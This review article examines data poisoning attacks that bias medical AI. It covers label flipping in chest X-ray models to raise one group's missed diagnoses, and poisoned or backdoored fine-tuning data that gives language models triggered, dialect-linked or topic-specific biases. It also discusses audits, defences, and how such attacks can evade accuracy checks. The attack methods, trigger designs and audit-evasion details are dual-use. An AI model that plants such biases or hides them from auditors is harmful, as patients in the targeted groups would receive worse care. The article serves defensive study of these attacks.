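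Within a single experiment, the scores for men and women must have opposite signs, unless both are zero, because the overall false negative rate is an average of the two sexes' rates. Suppose half the pneumonia cases are in women, and an attack raises women's false negative rate from 20% to 60% while men's stays at 20%. The overall rate rises from 20% to 40%, so women's score goes from 0 to +20 points and men's from 0 to −20, even though men's rate hasn't changed. A negative score for men therefore does not show that the attack left them unaffected, and the auditor has to look at their actual error rate.

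The published definition would not generally give men and women exactly opposite scores, such as 3.91 and −3.91. The two gaps differ in size unless men and women have equal numbers of pneumonia cases. A logistic curve also stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot fit negative gaps. First rescaling each sex's gaps to run from 0 to 1 would make the scores exact opposites, because men's rescaled gap would then always be 1 minus women's, but the published formula does not include this step.

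Rescaling would also turn the score into a measure of how steadily the gap grew, with little information about how many extra patients the model missed. A gap that grew from 0 to 2 points could get the same score as one that grew from 0 to 40 if both followed the same pattern.

The choice of formula also affects which groups look most vulnerable. Kulkarni and colleagues compare three versions of the score in an appendix. In two of them, smaller groups looked more vulnerable, with correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between score and group size. In the version they adopted, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant. Harm to a small group affects the overall results less, but these experiments don't settle whether small groups are also easier to bias.

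### Is the attack undetectable?

Kulkarni and colleagues call an attack "undetectable" if it harms the targeted group without affecting the overall results. A developer who looks only at overall performance would miss such an attack, but comparing false negative rates between groups could reveal it. The researchers measured the harm this way, and they recommend this kind of subgroup analysis as a safeguard.

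Comparing AUCs could miss the attack. Even with three quarters of the labels altered, the AUC had not changed significantly for women or for the under-20s. Suppose a network learns the altered labels perfectly and can recognise which patients belong to the targeted group. If a random share r of that group's pneumonia labels is wrong, the network's probability for each of these patients becomes

(1 − r) × original probability.

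With r = 0.75, one patient's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's from 0.4 to 0.1. The first patient still ranks above the second, so the AUC within the group stays the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, the network now misses the first patient. When r reaches 1, every probability is zero and the ranking disappears. The experimental results fit this pattern, since the AUC for the under-20s fell below the overall figure only between 75% and 100%.

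False negative rates can also mislead an auditor who only compares groups with each other. When the under-20s' rate was 5 points above the overall rate, the difference was not statistically significant, even with 415 test images from that group. But the group's rate was significantly higher than it had been with the network trained on the original labels. That earlier rate was lower than average, so the first part of the increase only brought the group closer to everyone else. An auditor could catch this by testing a new model and a trusted earlier one on the same patients and comparing each group's results.

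The audit also needs reliable test labels. Random errors may not hide the harm completely. Suppose a test set has 200 sick patients under 20, and 150 of them, chosen at random, have been mislabelled. If the model finds a fifth of the sick patients, it should find about 10 of the 50 who are still labelled correctly, so the measured false negative rate is still about 80%. But the estimate is less precise, and if all 200 are mislabelled, the rate can't be measured. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the patients the model misses may also be the ones mislabelled in the test set.

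Finally, the data must record which group each patient belongs to. VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, does not include race or insurance, so *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) could not compare false negative rates by either. A network can still recognise the groups when these details are left out.

A careful audit with good labels and enough patients can therefore find the attack, so calling it "undetectable" is too strong. It can still pass a check of overall accuracy, and sometimes a quick comparison of groups.

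### Deliberate tampering and ordinary mistakes

A wrong label has the same effect on training whether an attacker added it deliberately or a radiologist made a mistake. Ceccon and colleagues were studying ordinary label bias when they relabelled a fifth of women's positive cases as negative, but an attacker could make the same kind of change. Solans and colleagues note that people labelling images could also bias a model by accident if they systematically mislabel people with a certain skin colour.

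Kulkarni and colleagues argue that altered labels may not stand out because medical datasets already contain many errors. Some come from automatic labeling software, others from clinicians' biases or disagreements. In CheXpert, however, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that disagreement between radiologists was not concentrated in any subgroup. If that is typical, a cluster of doubtful labels in one group would be a reason to investigate. Checking for disagreement would still miss mistakes that all the radiologists make.

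An auditor can measure the harm without knowing its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Correcting the labels may be enough after an honest mistake, but an attacker who still has access can change them again.

### Who could tamper with the data

The attack on the X-ray model required access only to the training labels and patients' age and sex. The attacker did not have to alter the images or the finished model. People who label, combine or store the data might therefore be able to carry it out. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention outsiders who intercept a dataset after its creators have finished it.

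Chang and colleagues describe an insider who decides which records enter the dataset, or whose own decisions later become training labels. A hospital employee could be in either position. Solans and colleagues say the attacker could also be a developer or, where data come from open sources such as online surveys, a member of the public.

The motive is clearer outside medicine. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might profit from biased decisions about loans, or make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it. Kulkarni and colleagues believe there are strong incentives to interfere with medical models, but give no example of who would gain by harming one group of patients.

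None of these studies reports a real case of someone deliberately biasing a diagnostic model this way. Their evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own copies of a dataset. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a hospital that found the wrong labels might mistake them for ordinary errors.

### Defences

According to Kulkarni and colleagues, existing defences against altered labels mostly address random errors, not errors that all skew the same way within one group. In 2020, Mehrabi and colleagues left open whether defences against attacks on accuracy would also work against attacks on fairness. More recent work offers partial answers.

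One approach is to look for the most harmful training examples. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training image contributed to a model's mistakes on test images, and tests the method on CheXpert X-rays with artificially altered labels. A hospital could recheck the images with the highest scores first. The method needs reliable test labels because it starts from mistakes on the test set.

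Another defence applies when several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a central server compares the accuracy each participant reports with the accuracy expected from that participant's mix of classes. It also checks each participant's proposed changes to the model's last layer. In a test on CIFAR-10, the method identified every one of the 40% of participants who had mislabelled all their images, and it excluded no honest participant. But CIFAR-10 contains no patient data, so the result does not show whether the method would catch a hospital that mislabelled only its youngest patients.

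A developer can also try to calculate a limit on the damage from poisoned data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates how far a given amount of poisoning could lower a model's accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers pre-trained a model to separate healthy from diseased retinal scans, then fine-tuned its last layers on scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), some of which they had labelled as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the calculated limits. A hospital worried about one group would need similar limits on that group's false negative rate.

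The most direct defence against an attack on one group is to stop the model from recognising the group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tried this with frozen features from a foundation model for CT scans. Their method removed much of the information about age and sex, lowering the AUC for predicting sex from 0.999 to 0.669. They then trained classifiers to predict lung cancer within one or two years, reversing the cancer labels for a growing share of one sex. The difference in sensitivity between men and women rose to almost 100 percentage points for cancer within a year with the original features, but never exceeded 4.6 points with the altered ones.

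The small gap between the sexes does not show that the defence protected the targeted patients. The wrong labels were still in the training data, and a model that cannot tell men from women cannot confine the damage to one sex. The classifier could therefore have worked well for both sexes or badly for both. Zheng and colleagues report good accuracy without an attack but give no accuracy figures for the poisoned classifiers. The sensitivity and false positive rate for each sex under attack would show which happened.

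## Deliberately biasing a language model through fine-tuning

An attacker can bias an X-ray model by changing its training labels, as Kulkarni and colleagues did with pneumonia labels. A language model learns from written answers, so an attacker can add answers that insult one group, present a topic in a slanted way or give worse medical advice. Attackers also have more places to tamper, because a language model and its fine-tuning data may pass through several organisations before they reach a hospital.

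### Where tampering can enter

Developers often fine-tune language models on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, and many download this data from public collections. Anyone who can add examples to such a collection can influence models they have no access to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that most research on these attacks assumes attackers can add examples in this way.

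An attacker can also bias a model through a shared adapter, because a developer who downloads one may have no way to see what data it was trained on. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who supply bad data for someone else to train on from attackers who run the training themselves and hand over the result. Someone who publishes an adapter can control the training, and so can use far more poisoned examples than someone who slips a few into a public dataset. A company that fine-tunes models for others has the same control. Some companies also let customers upload data to fine-tune a model that the company hosts, so a customer could upload poisoned data.

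When hospitals train a model jointly without pooling their records, no hospital can inspect the training examples that caused another's suspicious weight changes. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider staff with routine access to records the most feasible attackers, because adding data is already part of their job.

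### Constant and triggered bias

Some planted biases are always present. For example, a triage model might rate women's pain as less urgent than men's in every case. Others appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, subject or style of writing.

A triggered bias is harder to find than a constant one because the audit's test cases have to include the trigger. Suppose auditors run a counterfactual test on 500 cases, changing only the patient's sex. If a constant bias changes one answer in ten, about 50 cases will show it. If the bias depends on a phrase that occurs in one case in 5,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 500 cases contains it. Even if one does, a single changed answer will look like ordinary variation.

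An attacker can also tie a bias to one kind of task, with no special trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones, which worked a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into a piece of creative writing. In the main test, writing a poem from a title, 11 of the models included the item in more than 70% of their poems under the set-up that affected them most. On unrelated tasks, the item appeared in under 0.5% of answers on average. Scores on three standard tests changed by about one point, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the bias. However, a country name in a poem is harmless, and the average success rate across all set-ups was only 39%.

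### Planting a bias linked to dialect

A dialect can also act as a trigger, and it would affect many more people than a rare phrase. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested this with African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They used adapters to fine-tune two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with poisoned examples, which paired a request in AAVE with a reply based on one of ten racial stereotypes.

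They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity detector, where a higher score means a more toxic reply.

| Ordinary examples (approximate) | Poisoned examples | 1B model: AAVE | 1B model: standard | 3B model: AAVE | 3B model: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
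| 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, toxicity rose much more for AAVE than for standard English in both models, though standard English was also affected. In the smaller model, a gap was already visible with 40 poisoned examples. A fairly small amount of poisoned data can therefore worsen a dialect gap.

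The results of Abbas and colleagues don't support their conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. The larger model did worse with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, but the smaller one did far worse with 200 among 15,000. Four of the larger model's six poisoned versions were less toxic on AAVE prompts than its unpoisoned version. The scores have no margins of error, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

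The toxicity detector may also have missed some of the harm. When Abbas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes, it found them in up to 72% of the larger model's replies to AAVE prompts, and also in replies from versions with low toxicity scores. However, they listed the stereotypes in their instructions and asked how biased each reply was towards Black people, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to report them.

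When the researchers asked for racist text, the original models refused, but the poisoned ones produced slurs that did not appear in the poisoned examples. The models had presumably learned the slurs in pre-training, so the poisoning seems to have exposed this inherited bias by weakening the safety training that had suppressed it.

Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reported that a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. One of their datasets had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them hostile answers about Joe Biden. Larger models generally picked up more of this bias, but in the Gemma 2 family the larger ones picked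 up less. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size among models with 2 to 32 billion weights. A developer therefore can't assume from a model's size that it is safe.

### Which biases were easier to plant

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a company that deliberately biases its own model before releasing it. They tried to make models more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. The trigger for the bias was a particular word in some versions and the subject itself in others. They poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training data.

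GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original model's answers averaged 0.13. Negative biases triggered by the subject raised the average to between 0.21 and 0.48, depending on the method, while those triggered by a word raised it to between 0.17 and 0.22. Attempts to plant a positive bias hardly changed the score, lowering it to 0.10 at best. Most of the biased models scored close to the original's 46% on a general knowledge test.

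Das and colleagues suggest that positive bias was harder to introduce because the model was already positive about these topics, and because it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. The rating scale may also be responsible. Its bottom end covers everything from the absence of negativity to open support, so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one could both score close to zero. A scale from hostile to enthusiastic, with neutral in the middle, would test positive bias more fairly.

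They then tried two defences. The first retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. This weakened the biases but left some of the strongest negative ones in place, and it substantially lowered the model's general accuracy. In some models with a planted positive bias, it made the answers more negative than the original model's.

The second defence runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the reference does, the reference supplies the word instead. This brought the scores closer to normal with little loss of accuracy, but it requires memory for two models. The test also used the best possible reference, the model that the researchers had started from. A hospital that has downloaded a model of uncertain origin may have no clean version to compare it with.

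### When clean data make the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of a few bad examples.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text doesn't show them. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for requests without the name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same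 number of steps had no effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

They found the same pattern in other settings. The table shows how often the planted trait appeared when the input contained the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Trait | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
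| Answers that cheat a grading script | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 7% | 16% |
| Pictures of digits with a white patch | Misreads other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

The cheating experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its training sets all had 970 examples, so the set that produced the higher rate had only a fifth as many poisoned examples. The increase was modest, though, and each figure is the highest rate a run reached during training.

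According to Clarke and colleagues, the effect arises because the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the examples don't show which of them goes with the trait. Fine-tuning tends to link the trait to the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model's weights, and the trait then doesn't appear when someone asks about something else. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the trait than the task.

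They express this with a regression model. The share of the trait that appears in response to ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, using 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives

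L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

The experiments' results are broadly consistent. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, the rate with general instructions was 10%, between the rates for poison alone and for closely matched clean data.

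Dilution sometimes works. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German trait regardless of how many clean ones it saw, although adding more clean data weakened the effect when the poisoned share was very low. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which clean data nearly eliminated a planted trait. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in harmless examples could make a model look normal in standard tests while it still misbehaved in contexts that resembled the bad training data.

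In the dialect study, adding clean data may have strengthened the effect of the poisoned data. With 200 poisoned examples, when the number of clean examples increased from about 4,000 to 15,000, toxicity on AAVE prompts rose in three of the four models for which Abbas and colleagues published scores and fell sharply in the fourth. The clean examples were general instructions, which should have had little effect according to the regression model, so chance or longer training could also explain the increases.

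Something similar could happen by accident. Suppose one clinic's notes understate how ill some patients are and follow a distinctive template. A model trained on these notes along with accurate ones from other clinics might learn to understate those patients' illness only when that template appears. This is speculative, since none of Clarke and colleagues' experiments used clinical data or compared groups of patients. Nearly all their language experiments trained adapters on two small models. When they fully fine-tuned one of those models, the German trait usually disappeared later in training.

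### How realistic the attacks are

Researchers planted all these biases in their own models. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways to poison health-care AI, but call them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents".

Most of the models were also small by current standards. That matters less in medicine than elsewhere, because privacy rules often require hospitals to run models on their own computers (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*). Large commercial models have been vulnerable too. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-4 and GPT-4o nearly maximal scores for political bias, although OpenAI's checks blocked a smaller model trained on the same data.

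Some evidence comes from medical tasks. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on hospital notes paired with harmful advice. The model then recommended vaccination for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after training on good advice, yet it scored only 3 points lower on medical exam questions. The attack required a lot of poisoned data and affected patients in general. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, showed that altering 1% of the data could make a medical chatbot serve one ethnic group worse, with a difference of 23 percentage points.

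The access an attacker needs varies widely. Sun and colleagues needed only ten examples, but they planted something trivial. Das and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete control of training, which is unrealistic for an outsider but normal for whoever publishes a model. The most plausible threat is therefore probably a finished model or adapter from an unfamiliar source, since its maker can use as much poisoned data as necessary and the people who download it never see that data.

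### What developers can check

Goh and colleagues recommend recording where each dataset and model came from and what anyone has done to it since. For hospital notes, the record would include the computer system that produced them and the dates they cover. If something looks wrong, a developer can then remove one source and retrain, although the record does not prove that the data are harmless. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing datasets, so that these cannot become triggers.

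Goh and colleagues also recommend testing clinical reasoning, because they expect a tampered model to struggle with complicated cases. Such tests might expose a general flaw, but they would probably miss a bias as narrow as the ones Sun and colleagues planted unless the tests included the affected task.

Developers can also look for tampering by giving the same cases to the fine-tuned model, its base model and a version trained without the doubtful data. Suppose that adding "needs an interpreter" to a case lowers its urgency 2% of the time in the base model, 3% in a model trained without an outside dataset and 11% in one trained with it. The outside dataset is then the likely cause, whether or not anyone planted the bias. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest making this comparison on the full mixture of data, because a dataset that has no effect alone may have one when combined with others.

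Comparing the weights themselves is less promising for now. Yang and colleagues found that adapters trained on poisoned answers had larger weights than clean ones, but they tested only 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data. The difference might be too small to detect at 1%.

Counterfactual tests should vary the setting as well as the patient. A developer could change the patient's race, sex, age or language in cases that also differ in dialect, task and note template. Testing ten patient details in 20 settings, with 50 cases for each combination, would take 10,000 comparisons, which a computer can run unattended. This should catch a bias that appears only in a certain dialect or common task, but probably not one that appears only with a rare phrase.

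If the developer finds a planted bias, more training may not remove it. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) notes that methods for reducing bias generally assume it arose by accident, and Goh and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour survived standard safety training. Starting over from a model with a documented history may be safer than trying to repair the biased one.
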